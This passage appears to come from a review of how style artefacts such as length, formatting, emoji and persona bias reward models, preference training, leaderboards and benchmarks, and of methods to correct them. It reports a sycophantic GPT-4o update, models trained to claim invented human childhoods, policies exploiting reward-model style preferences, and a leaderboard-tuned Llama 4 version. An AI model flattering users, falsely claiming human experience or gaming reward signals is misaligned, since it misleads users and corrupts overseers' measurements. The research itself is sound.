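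They tested this on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, their model scored 44.0 with an average of 8,760 tokens, compared with 41.0 and 12,885 tokens for ordinary GRPO. With a reward model instead of a checker, answers grew moderately longer at first and then became shorter.

Penalising length can also affect other behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama model with GRPO and a penalty per token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, dropped from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Neither accuracy nor confidence changed without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes. The researchers suggest that it discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and which reward models already tend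 to score lower.

The training algorithm can change answer length even when the reward stays the same. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) compared GRPO with a related algorithm, GSPO, on the same model with everything else unchanged. Answers became longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. Growing answer length during training is therefore not enough to show that the reward model favours long answers.

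### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Before the release, most automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.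 OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

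## What does a model learn when the preferred answers are written in character?

Çalık and Akkus used their friendly and formal answers to train three open models with DPO: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Nemo 12B. They started from the instruction-tuned versions and went through the 10,884 pairs once, with β = 0.1. To protect the models' other abilities, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Training took two to four hours per model.

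Afterwards, people compared answers from each trained model and its original, and chose the more human-like one. Çalık and Akkus also ran six standard benchmarks, including IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase.

| Model | Votes for the trained model as more human-like | Change in IFEval score (points) | Average change on the other five benchmarks (points) |
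|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.6% | −9.1 | −0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.5% | −3.0 | +0.36 |
| Mistral Nemo | 79.6% | −9.3 | +1.07 |

### What the voters judged

Çalık and Akkus collected 2,000 votes on 500 questions generated in the same way as the training questions. Most of the voters were high school students, generally non-native speakers of English. The votes show that the models learned the style and used it on new questions of a familiar kind. Nobody asked the voters whether they found the answers useful or true, or whether they would want a chatbot to talk like this.

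The trained models won these votes even though the researchers had removed all emoji from the answers, which still differed in vocabulary, anecdotes and opinions. Removing emoji didn't fully hide which model was which, because the original models often said that they were only language models. That makes it easy to decide which answer sounds more human. A printed conversation with the trained Llama model contains several emoji, but no voter saw the answers with emoji, so we can't tell from the votes whether they would have helped or hurt.

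### Why exact instructions suffered

Çalık and Akkus don't report which IFEval instructions the trained models failed. The scores may be lower because the chosen answers often have features that break such instructions. For example, the friendly instruction encouraged questions back to the user, and an answer that ends with "What about you?" fails if the prompt requires a different closing phrase. The printed training questions also contain no conditions that a program could check, so these pairs didn't train the models to meet such conditions.

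Giving a model a persona can lower its instruction-following scores without any training. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist. They wrote each request with and without the role and added the same checkable instructions to both versions. With the role, the share of requests for which a model followed every instruction fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models tested. Adjusting for answer length hardly changed this result. Compliance fell most for instructions about an answer's content and less for those about its outer format.

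The roles also had benefits. For seven of the eight models, an AI judge scored the answers with a role higher on expert depth, by up to 20 points. However, Ji and colleagues warn that longer, more specific answers give a model more chances to include unsupported details. Of the 321 such failures they classified from the largest model they tested, about a third were unsupported statistics.

These roles are professions rather than friends, and they come from the prompt, so the experiment can't explain the drops after DPO. It does show that answering in a role can conflict with following exact instructions even when the model's weights don't change.

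### An invented childhood

When someone asked one of the trained models for its favourite childhood memory, it described a beach holiday at the age of eight, with siblings, sandcastles and a rainstorm. The original model said it was an AI without memories, then listed memories that people might cherish. Çalık and Akkus cite this as a case where voters clearly favoured the trained model for its conversational flow.

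That question assumes that the model had a childhood, so the trained model's answer might only have followed that premise. But in another conversation, when the user asks what it most enjoys writing, the trained Llama model replies that it likes writing stories about its childhood and that it loves food.

Neither user had asked for a character. The printed training rows contain a question and two answers, but not the model's instruction to chat like a human. DPO therefore teaches the model to answer ordinary questions in character. A developer can delete a persona prompt, but removing a persona learned this way takes further training or a return to the old weights.

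Çalık and Akkus recommend that developers make AI systems disclose that they are machines. But training on their preference pairs works against this, because it makes the disclosures in rejected answers less likely.

### Training a model to sound less human

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, used DPO to reduce human-like tone. They first needed a way to measure it, so they compared how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said":

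HumT = ln([P(He said *text*) + P(She said *text*)] / P(It said *text*))

The probabilities come from GPT-2, an older language model, and cover the first 300 characters of the text. "Hello!" gets a positive HumT score because people say it more often than things do, while computer code gets a negative score. Four annotators independently labelled text samples as human-like or not, and those they labelled human-like had higher HumT scores on average.

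Cheng and colleagues then scored how human-like responses were in five preference datasets, including PRISM, UltraFeedback and votes from Arena. In all five, preferred responses were less human-like, but only by 1–4%. The gap was largest in PRISM, where the average scores were about 0.04 and 0.08. Greetings were an exception, with preferred responses 3% more human-like, but the difference was not statistically significant.

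The compared responses answered the same prompt but could come from different models. In one printed pair, the prompt asks the model's age. Dolly, an early open model, says it is 30 years old and loses to a model that says it is an AI without a physical form. In another, a small Llama model only offers to help, while Claude gives the instructions. If weaker models chat more and answer less, votes against them will look like votes against a human-like tone. Cheng and colleagues note that quality and clarity go together with a less human-like tone.

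DumT is a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on 500 preference pairs in which the preferred response also had the lower HumT score. Çalık and Akkus had trained the same Llama model, among others, to sound more human-like. DumT's answers had a lower average HumT score than those of the original model or of a second model trained for comparison on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs.

DumT also scored 0.70 on RewardBench, compared with 0.65 for the original and 0.67 for the second model. Part of this gain may come from the benchmark's own style differences. In its mathematics subset, the pronoun "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones, so a model could do well there by giving lower scores to answers that contain "I". In the chat subset, the correct answers are more human-like, and DumT's score fell.

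Finally, people compared DumT's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts where the two differed noticeably in tone, with three people judging each prompt. DumT won 40% of the comparisons and the original won 36%, with no clear preference in the rest. The difference, about 200 prompts against 180, is not statistically significant. This test only shows that people liked the less human-like answers about as much as the original ones, although Cheng and colleagues describe them as preferred.

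In their comments, annotators who chose the original said it was friendly and engaging. Those who chose DumT said it was less wordy and gave more detail, or objected to false emotion. One disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry", because AI systems don't feel things.

### How both results can hold

People in the first study picked the more human-like answer, which measures how well a model imitates people, while those in the second picked the answer they preferred. The same person could say that the beach holiday answer sounds more human and still prefer the one that admits to being an AI.

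The prompts differed too. Many of Çalık and Akkus's questions invite small talk, while DumT's test prompts include requests for code and questions about abortion. A story from one's own life suits small talk better than it suits those prompts. DumT also had its largest lead, 44% against 35%, on PRISM, which has many questions about values.

The studies also changed different features of the answers. DumT mostly removes remarks such as "A great choice!" from answers that are otherwise similar, while the friendly training adds jokes, opinions and a personal history. Someone who dislikes both the empty compliment and the standard disclaimer might prefer an answer with neither. This would fit Movva and colleagues' finding that PRISM annotators preferred responses that didn't mention being an AI.

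Neither study measured how emoji affect preferences. Çalık and Akkus removed emoji from the test, and HumT scores the text as a whole.

### OpenAI's goblins

A playful character can also introduce a habit its designers never intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in unrelated conversations, usually as metaphors.

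OpenAI first noticed this in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so staff checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked them to include it in the check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't consider this alarming at the time.

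The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, with a prompt that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The remaining third of the mentions came from conversations without that personality.

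The prompt could account for some of the whimsy. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI took responses that its models had written during reinforcement learning and, for each task, compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. That figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were, or how often a response with creatures beat one without them within a dataset.

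Training applied this reward only to responses written with the Nerdy prompt, so the investigators tracked how often the words appeared with and without that prompt during training. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled from 3% to 9% with the prompt, they might have tripled from 0.03% to 0.09% without it. We would expect this if training raised the log-odds of the word by the same amount everywhere, because an equal increase in log-odds multiplies a rare word's probability by about the same factor in every context.

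OpenAI thinks that a feedback loop then reinforced the habit:

1. The reward favoured playful responses, and some of these mentioned creatures.
2. The model learned to mention creatures more often.
3. Developers used some of the model's responses as examples for SFT.
4. Training on these examples made the words more likely again.

A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

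OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. Retiring the personality reduced mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4, although it never offered the personality. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request.

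### What the goblin evidence establishes

The creatures were clearly concentrated in one personality, and the reward clearly tended to favour responses that mentioned them. It's less clear whether the reward favoured the words themselves, because responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Counterfactual pairs could separate the two explanations, for example by replacing "a little goblin in your code" with "a little bug in your code" and scoring both versions. OpenAI doesn't report such a test. The distinction has little effect on the policy at first, because it learns to repeat whatever its high-scoring responses contain, but it matters more to a developer who wants to keep the playfulness and remove the goblins.

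The spread from Nerdy training to other conversations is also an inference, and OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" it. The matching increases fit this explanation, but they would also fit a shared cause, such as another reward or a batch of SFT examples that affected both kinds of response. Training the same model without the Nerdy reward would help distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI's account includes no such run. It also gives no estimate of how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from recycled responses.

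Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when a habit like this spreads to other prompts. They used SFT to make small Qwen and Llama models say "goblin". Each training run used a different fixed prompt, and the models were then tested under other prompts. A Qwen model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under others, so the habit spread widely. After training under a "playful mentor" prompt, the rate was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others, so the habit was mostly limited to that prompt.

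Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, which a model uses when the prompt doesn't specify one and which also influences the other characters it plays. Training changes this persona more when the training prompt produces internal activity similar to the default's. Across their training runs, habits taught under prompts further from the default usually spread less, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

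On its own, this would suggest that a habit learned under the Nerdy prompt should have stayed mostly in Nerdy conversations. But when Zhao and colleagues taught a model to mention goblins first without any special prompt and then under a persona prompt, the average gap fell from 64 points to 5. This could be partly because the first stage had already taught the habit everywhere. Yet goblin training in the first stage also made a different habit, sycophancy, spread more widely when they taught it in the second stage.

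If OpenAI's recycled examples included ordinary conversations, they could have worked like that first stage. This is only a possible explanation, because the laboratory models were much smaller and learned from examples instead of a reward. The same theory predicts that the character will spread widely in Çalık and Akkus's models, since their pairs attach it to ordinary questions without a persona prompt.

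### When staying in character is the task

When a user asks the model to play a character, a reply in the plain assistant voice is a failure. If the character is angry, a reward model for role-play should score an angry reply above a polite one. Reward models trained on general preferences often can't do this reliably.

Ding and colleagues tested reward models on pairs that shared a character description and conversation and differed only in the last reply. The table shows how often some of these models, and GPT-4o as an AI judge, scored the chosen reply higher. "Attractiveness" is their term for holding the user's interest with expressive language.

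| Judge | Average over seven abilities | Staying in character | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoleRM | 88.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |
| InternLM2 20B | 70.6% | 67.6% | 75.0% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 70.1% | 67.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 66.9% | 67.7% |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 52.0% | 45.1% | 57.4% |
| OffsetBias | 47.2% | 39.4% | 45.6% |

OffsetBias, the retrained version of FsfairX, did no better than guessing. Ding and colleagues didn't test FsfairX itself, so their table can't show whether retraining it to remove biases also removed its ability to judge style. Judging by the percentages, each ability was tested on only about 50–70 pairs, so individual scores are imprecise.

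They trained their own reward model, RoleRM, on about 205,000 pairs derived from human rankings of role-play replies, together with other role-play data and general preference pairs. Some of its lead probably comes from learning the test's standards, because the training and test data drew on the same role-play collections and similar criteria. The annotators who ranked the training replies were also told to penalise wordy ones, typically those over 80 words, so a reward model that preferred long answers would often be wrong on such data.

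Ding and colleagues report evidence that style differences distorted people's judgements too. In their test, the human-written lines sometimes looked less polished than the model's replies, and rephrasing those lines reduced annotators' disagreement from 14.2% to 2.8%.

Fang and colleagues changed the reward model's loss instead:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − M), with M = ln(p_chosen/p_rejected)

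Here each p is the probability that the reward model, used as an ordinary language model, assigns to a reply. M is positive when the chosen reply is more probable, and training then pushes for a larger gap in score. A negative M suggests that the label may be wrong, so the pair has less influence. For two replies with equal scores, the factor that sets the size of the update is 0.73 when M = 1 and 0.27 when M = −1. A second term in the loss maintains the model's ability to write role-play. The formula as written doesn't correct for length, so M tends to be larger when the rejected reply is longer, whatever its quality.

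An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model agreed with human labels on only 51–52% of pairs about characters it hadn't seen in training. With the new loss and extra training pairs, collected and edited for the purpose, agreement rose to 63–64%. According to *CPO* (2025), the score of a single role-play reply depends heavily on chance and on the wording of the judge's instructions, so its method compares replies with one another.

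Fang and colleagues then used their reward model to train Qwen 2.5 7B with DPO. On their English test, the average score GPT-4o gave for the character's behaviour, which covers actions, expressions and tone, rose from 3.92 to 4.22 out of 5. The score for knowledge of the character rose only from 3.66 to 3.70, and empathy fell from 3.90 to 3.65. They found that a character's appeal was generally easier to improve than its knowledge, and suggest that appeal depends more on imitating surface patterns of language. The scoring criteria may also have contributed to the gain in behaviour. The criteria printed in the paper for Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in *Game of Thrones*, include emotional expression, words about dragons or fire, and descriptions of body language.

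## How do style artefacts distort leaderboards and benchmarks?

A leaderboard combines voters' choices between answers into one score per model. If voters favour a style, a developer can raise a model's score by changing how it writes, without making it more accurate. Automatic benchmarks have the same weakness if their AI judge or reward model favours a style.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025 and advertised a score of 1417 on Arena, then called LMArena, which was higher than GPT-4o's score and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Testers then found that the leaderboard version was not the one people could download. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions of its models and that this one was optimised for chat. Arena's rules did not forbid customised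 versions, and Meta had labelled this one "Experimental".

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons so that people could judge for themselves. It wrote that Meta should have made clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reprinted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the published answers as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji.

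The experimental version ranked second. It ranked fifth with style control, which adjusted for length and formatting but not yet for emoji. The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April.

The drop from second to fifth estimates how much length and formatting contributed. The much larger gap between the two versions could also reflect differences in tone or content, because Meta did more than reformat the same answers. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences, and The Decoder notes that the score gaps between models were often marginal.

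It isn't clear that the emoji helped. Arena's regression later gave emoji count a coefficient close to zero. In March 2025, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o and listed "Fewer emojis" among the changes, and Willison reports that the new version reached second place. OpenAI also announced better coding and instruction-following, so this doesn't show that using fewer emoji raised the score, but a model could evidently rank that high without using more.

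### Choosing the best of many versions

Meta had also tested other versions on Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the image-understanding leaderboard. Arena let some developers test several versions at once, see the scores, and publish only the best one.

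Publishing only the best score from several versions of a model raises that score even if the versions are identical, because each score depends on a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The 95% margin of error was about 21 points either way, or a standard error of about 11 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high.

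The gain can be larger when the versions differ. Two versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models scoring between them. The researchers also simulated the effect, but the size of the simulated gain is uncertain because they report about 100 points for ten versions in their summary and about 50 points for 20 versions in their main text.

Choosing the version with the most votes is like best-of-n sampling over whole models instead of single answers. If the versions differ in style, the developer will tend to pick the style that voters like. However, Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so we don't know how much style influenced Meta's choice.

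Developers can also train on conversations from Arena. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic benchmark that resembles Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. The model may have learned a popular style, how to answer the kinds of questions that Arena's users ask, or both. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

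### Rankings after adjusting for style

Arena introduced style control in August 2024. The method adds style terms to the regression that estimates each model's strength, then ranks models by those estimates. Li and colleagues controlled for length, headings, bold type and lists. They divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. A 20-token gap is therefore 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020), but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60).

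The ranking changed noticeably. Two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the GPT-4o version used in ChatGPT, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

In April 2025, Chen and colleagues also adjusted the ranking for emoji count and tone. Compared with the unadjusted ranking, Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose style is more restrained, rose.

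We can convert the coefficients from that analysis into points on Arena's Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One unit of length is worth about 41 points, and one unit of emoji less than one. So if a model's answers were consistently one unit longer than its rivals', style control would lower its score by about 41 points relative to theirs. Adding emoji count to the regression would hardly change the score of a model that uses an ordinary number of emoji, so any further change probably comes mostly from tone.

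These adjustments rely on votes about answers that differ in many ways at once. If half of the advantage of longer answers came from the extra information in them, style control would still subtract all 41 points from a model that writes one unit more, even though it earned about 20 of them with better content. The correction can also be too small, because a model may win votes with a style the regression omits, such as flattery. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational, and they planned randomised trials of length and formatting, which could show different voters the same content in different styles.

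### What Arena does now

Arena still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*, and style control seems to be the default for ordinary text conversations. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style had different effects on answers from models that search the web, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It switched the leaderboard for those models to the plain Bradley-Terry model while it studied the difference, which implies that other leaderboards were using style control. The changelog runs to October 2026 and has no entry about adding emoji or tone to the default ranking.

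The different results for search show a limit of using one coefficient for every kind of prompt. If readers want a list of sources in a search answer but prefer paragraphs in a letter of condolence, an average coefficient for lists will be wrong for both.

In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from the 10% of one-to-one chats that it had been converting into comparisons between two models. It found that users in these chats favoured the answer on the left and favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term to its regression for each bias. The second bias might partly reflect style, because an answer from the same company's model may fit better with the conversation so far, but Arena doesn't give a cause.

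Arena has also changed its rules on unreleased models, and they now cover the central problem in the Maverick case. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that publishes an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

Developers can still test several versions privately. If they later release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These votes reduce the advantage from a lucky first score, but not from style, because new voters will probably like the same style.

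### Benchmarks with automatic judges

AlpacaEval replaces human voters with an AI judge, which compares each model's answers with fixed reference answers. Because such judges favour long answers, researchers introduced a length-controlled version that uses a regression to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. Li and colleagues cite this version as an earlier use of the technique behind style control.

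Controlling for length doesn't remove the effect of formatting, so formatting may explain part of the increase in length-adjusted win rate that Zhang and colleagues got with iterative DPO.

Zhang and colleagues also used reward models to rank language models. When they replaced a reward model with a debiased one, Llama models fell in the ranking and Claude and GPT-4 models rose. This fits their training experiments, in which the Llama model often used bold type and lists. However, Arena's style control moved Llama 3.1 405B up. The two rankings used different judges and corrections, so neither result shows that Llama models in general rank where they do because of formatting. Debiasing may also have changed the reward model in other ways that could affect the ranking.

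### RM-Bench and the better-dressed wrong answer

A reward model can look accurate on a benchmark if the correct answers also have the style it rewards. This can easily happen when a strong language model writes the correct answers and a weaker one writes the incorrect answers. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the same model, GPT-4o, to write both kinds of answer in most of its tests.

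For factual questions, GPT-4o was given a special prompt that made it insert mistakes into its answers, and people checked that the mistakes were there. For mathematics and programming, each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, chosen from several samples. The safety questions test whether the reward model prefers a refusal when a request is harmful and a helpful answer when it only sounds harmful. An uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers.

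Combining the three styles of the correct answer with the three styles of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons:

| | Incorrect, short | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

To illustrate why the hard comparisons are difficult, Liu, Yao and colleagues use a question about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The table shows how a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three answers:

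| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct: one sentence that names superposition | 4.48 |
| Incorrect: the same sentence, with "entanglement" instead | 4.47 |
| Incorrect: the entanglement sentence plus a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

The correct word adds 0.01 points, while the extra clause adds 0.19. The clause is true of quantum mechanics in general, but it doesn't correct the mistake. From these scores, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that readers would choose the correct answer over the short incorrect one 50.2% of the time, and over the long incorrect one only 46% of the time.

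The differences in length are much larger in the benchmark itself. On factual questions, short correct answers average about 40 tokens, while detailed incorrect answers average 406 without formatting and 489 with it. Even the normal comparisons aren't perfectly balanced on these questions, because the detailed correct answers average only 351 tokens. In mathematics, the lengths match almost exactly.

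Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The model with the best overall score, a Skywork model, chose the correct answer in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, the last of which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on hard comparisons in mathematics and programming was only about 30%.

A reward model can score well on the hard comparisons by preferring plainer answers rather than by ignoring style. One that always chose the plainer answer would get every hard comparison right and every easy one wrong, so comparing the two scores is more informative than looking at the hard score alone. SOLAR-10.7B, a DPO model used as a reward model, scored 69.4% on the hard comparisons and 57.5% on the easy ones, so it seems to have preferred plainer answers.

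RM-Bench may help developers choose a reward model. Across four reward models with matching policies, RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' performance on mathematics, programming and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. With so few models, neither correlation was statistically significant.

### Adding a style to the worse answer

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which tests AI judges and reward models for 12 biases, including preferences for length, attractive formatting, emotional tone, flattery and confident language. The researchers started with pairs of answers that people had labelled. For the style tests, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash remove a feature from the better answer and add it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. They then measured how many of a judge's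 correct choices became incorrect.

Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept only those for which its choice still matched the human label. This removes pairs in which the rewriting changed which answer was better. It may also remove pairs in which the added style led Gemini to the wrong choice, and those could be the hardest for other judges.

The table covers some of the 18 judges and shows the percentage of each judge's correct choices that became incorrect. The overall figure also includes tests of other biases, such as gender and racial bias.

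| Judge | Formatting | Emotional tone | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1% | 5.5% | 10.2% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 20.4% | 4.7% | 11.4% |
| o4-mini | 13.7% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 46.8% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.1% | 22.3% | 35.2% |
| Prometheus 7B V2.0 | 53.2% | 51.4% | 42.4% |

Formatting caused errors more often than emotional tone did in all of these judges. The newer Skywork reward model did much better than its predecessor, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to larger and cleaner training data. Accuracy on the original pairs was a poor guide to how often a model made new mistakes. One Llama-based reward model matched the newer Skywork model's 83% accuracy on those pairs, but its overall rate of new mistakes was twice as high.

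For the best judges, these rates exaggerate the effect of the added features, because they count only changes from correct to incorrect, and any rewriting can change a close decision in either direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from correct to incorrect 384 times but from incorrect to correct 291 times, so its accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo made 1,087 changes for the worse and 118 for the better, which lowered its accuracy by about 22 points. For the newer Skywork model in the table, the difference between the two counts was not statistically significant.

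### Real votes against the richer style

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, built Arena-StyleConflict from 140,000 votes on Arena, without rewriting any of the answers. They looked for pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. They kept only English conversations with a single question, left out programming, and sampled 1,000 pairs.

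The researchers tested five small open reward models on all three benchmarks in September 2026. They used only the seven JudgeBiasBench tests that concern surface features of the answers, and they measured accuracy on the rewritten pairs instead of the rate of new mistakes. These are the scores before they applied any correction for bias:

| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBiasBench, seven tests | Arena-StyleConflict |
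|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 1.7B) | 60.0% | 73.9% | 22.9% |
| GRM 3B | 48.9% | 70.1% | 36.2% |
| GRM 8B | 50.9% | 70.1% | 34.1% |
| InternLM2 7B | 58.3% | 57.8% | 50.7% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 44.6% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Average | 52.5% | 67.0% | 32.8% |

The RM-Bench average isn't comparable with the lower 46.6% that the leading Skywork model scored in 2024. Liu, Miao and colleagues weighted every pair equally, so the relatively easy safety questions make up a third of the score. The original benchmark weights its four subjects equally, and by that method the five models average 46.0%. On factual questions alone, they average 26%.

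The low scores on Arena-StyleConflict also need careful interpretation. The benchmark includes only pairs in which the voter rejected the longer answer. If 60% of readers would prefer the longer answer but the one voter preferred the shorter one, the pair could still enter the benchmark, and a reward model that correctly predicted the majority's choice would get it wrong. A reward model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. The benchmark therefore measures how often a reward model scores the richer style higher when an individual voter rejected it, not how often most readers would disagree with the model.

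The three benchmarks also rank the models differently. Skywork V2 has the highest score on RM-Bench and JudgeBiasBench but the second-lowest on Arena-StyleConflict, while InternLM2 has the lowest score on JudgeBiasBench and the highest on Arena-StyleConflict. A developer who relied on one benchmark could choose a reward model that does badly on another. None of the benchmarks tests emoji separately, so a good score on all three wouldn't show that a reward model ignores emoji.

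## How can style be taken out of a reward model, and at what cost?

A developer whose reward model favours long or heavily formatted answers can change the preference pairs, change how the model learns from them, or adjust the finished model's scores. Researchers have tried all three for length and formatting. The experiments below don't target emoji, although a script can count emoji as easily as bold words.

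### Deleting every pair that has the style

Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair in UltraFeedback in which a response had bold type or a list. A reward model trained on the full dataset scored the bold version of an otherwise identical answer higher 89% of the time, and this fell to 49% for a model trained on the remaining pairs. For lists, the rate fell from 92.5% to 52.5%.

This removed 57% of the data, and average accuracy across the four categories of RewardBench fell from 84.5% to 78.4%. The researchers attribute the fall to the smaller dataset. The loss of a useful shortcut doesn't fully explain it, because they had removed the test pairs in which only one response had the format. But the deletion also removed most examples of answers organised as lists, so training another model on a random 43% of the pairs would have tested whether dataset size was the cause.

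Deleting pairs that contain emoji would discard much less data. Only about 1% of UltraFeedback's responses have emoji, so this would remove at most 2.1% of pairs. But the remaining pairs wouldn't determine how the reward model scores emoji, and a policy might still learn to use emoji to raise its score.

### Giving style a score of its own

Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping all the pairs and giving the reward model two outputs, a design that earlier researchers had used for length. One output, A, is meant to score quality, and the other, D, is meant to score the format. Their sum has to predict the labels:

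ranking loss = −ln σ((A_chosen + D_chosen) − (A_rejected + D_rejected))

A second term controls which output gets the credit for formatting:

penalty = λ × (|corr(A, n)| − corr(D, n))

Here n is the number of bold words or list items in a response, corr is the correlation across a batch of responses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training adds one penalty for the chosen responses and one for the rejected ones. To reduce these penalties, the model must make A uncorrelated with n and make D rise with n.

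After training, the developer should drop D and score responses with A. The paper states that the evaluation uses only D, but this looks like a mistake. Training makes D rise with the number of bold words, so D would score the bold version higher almost every time. The reported model scored it higher about half the time and did well on RewardBench, as we would expect from A.

The penalty is unreliable for rare formats. Bold type is rare enough in UltraFeedback that a batch may contain none, which leaves the correlation undefined. With only one or two bold responses, the correlation is erratic. The researchers therefore sorted the pairs by whether they contained the format, and skipped the penalty for batches without it.

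| Correction | Bold version chosen | List version chosen | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Deleting pairs with either format | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Two outputs, bold only, unsorted | 56.0% | – | 76.1% |
| Two outputs, bold only, sorted | 54.5% | – | 85.6% |
| Two outputs, bold and lists, sorted | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |

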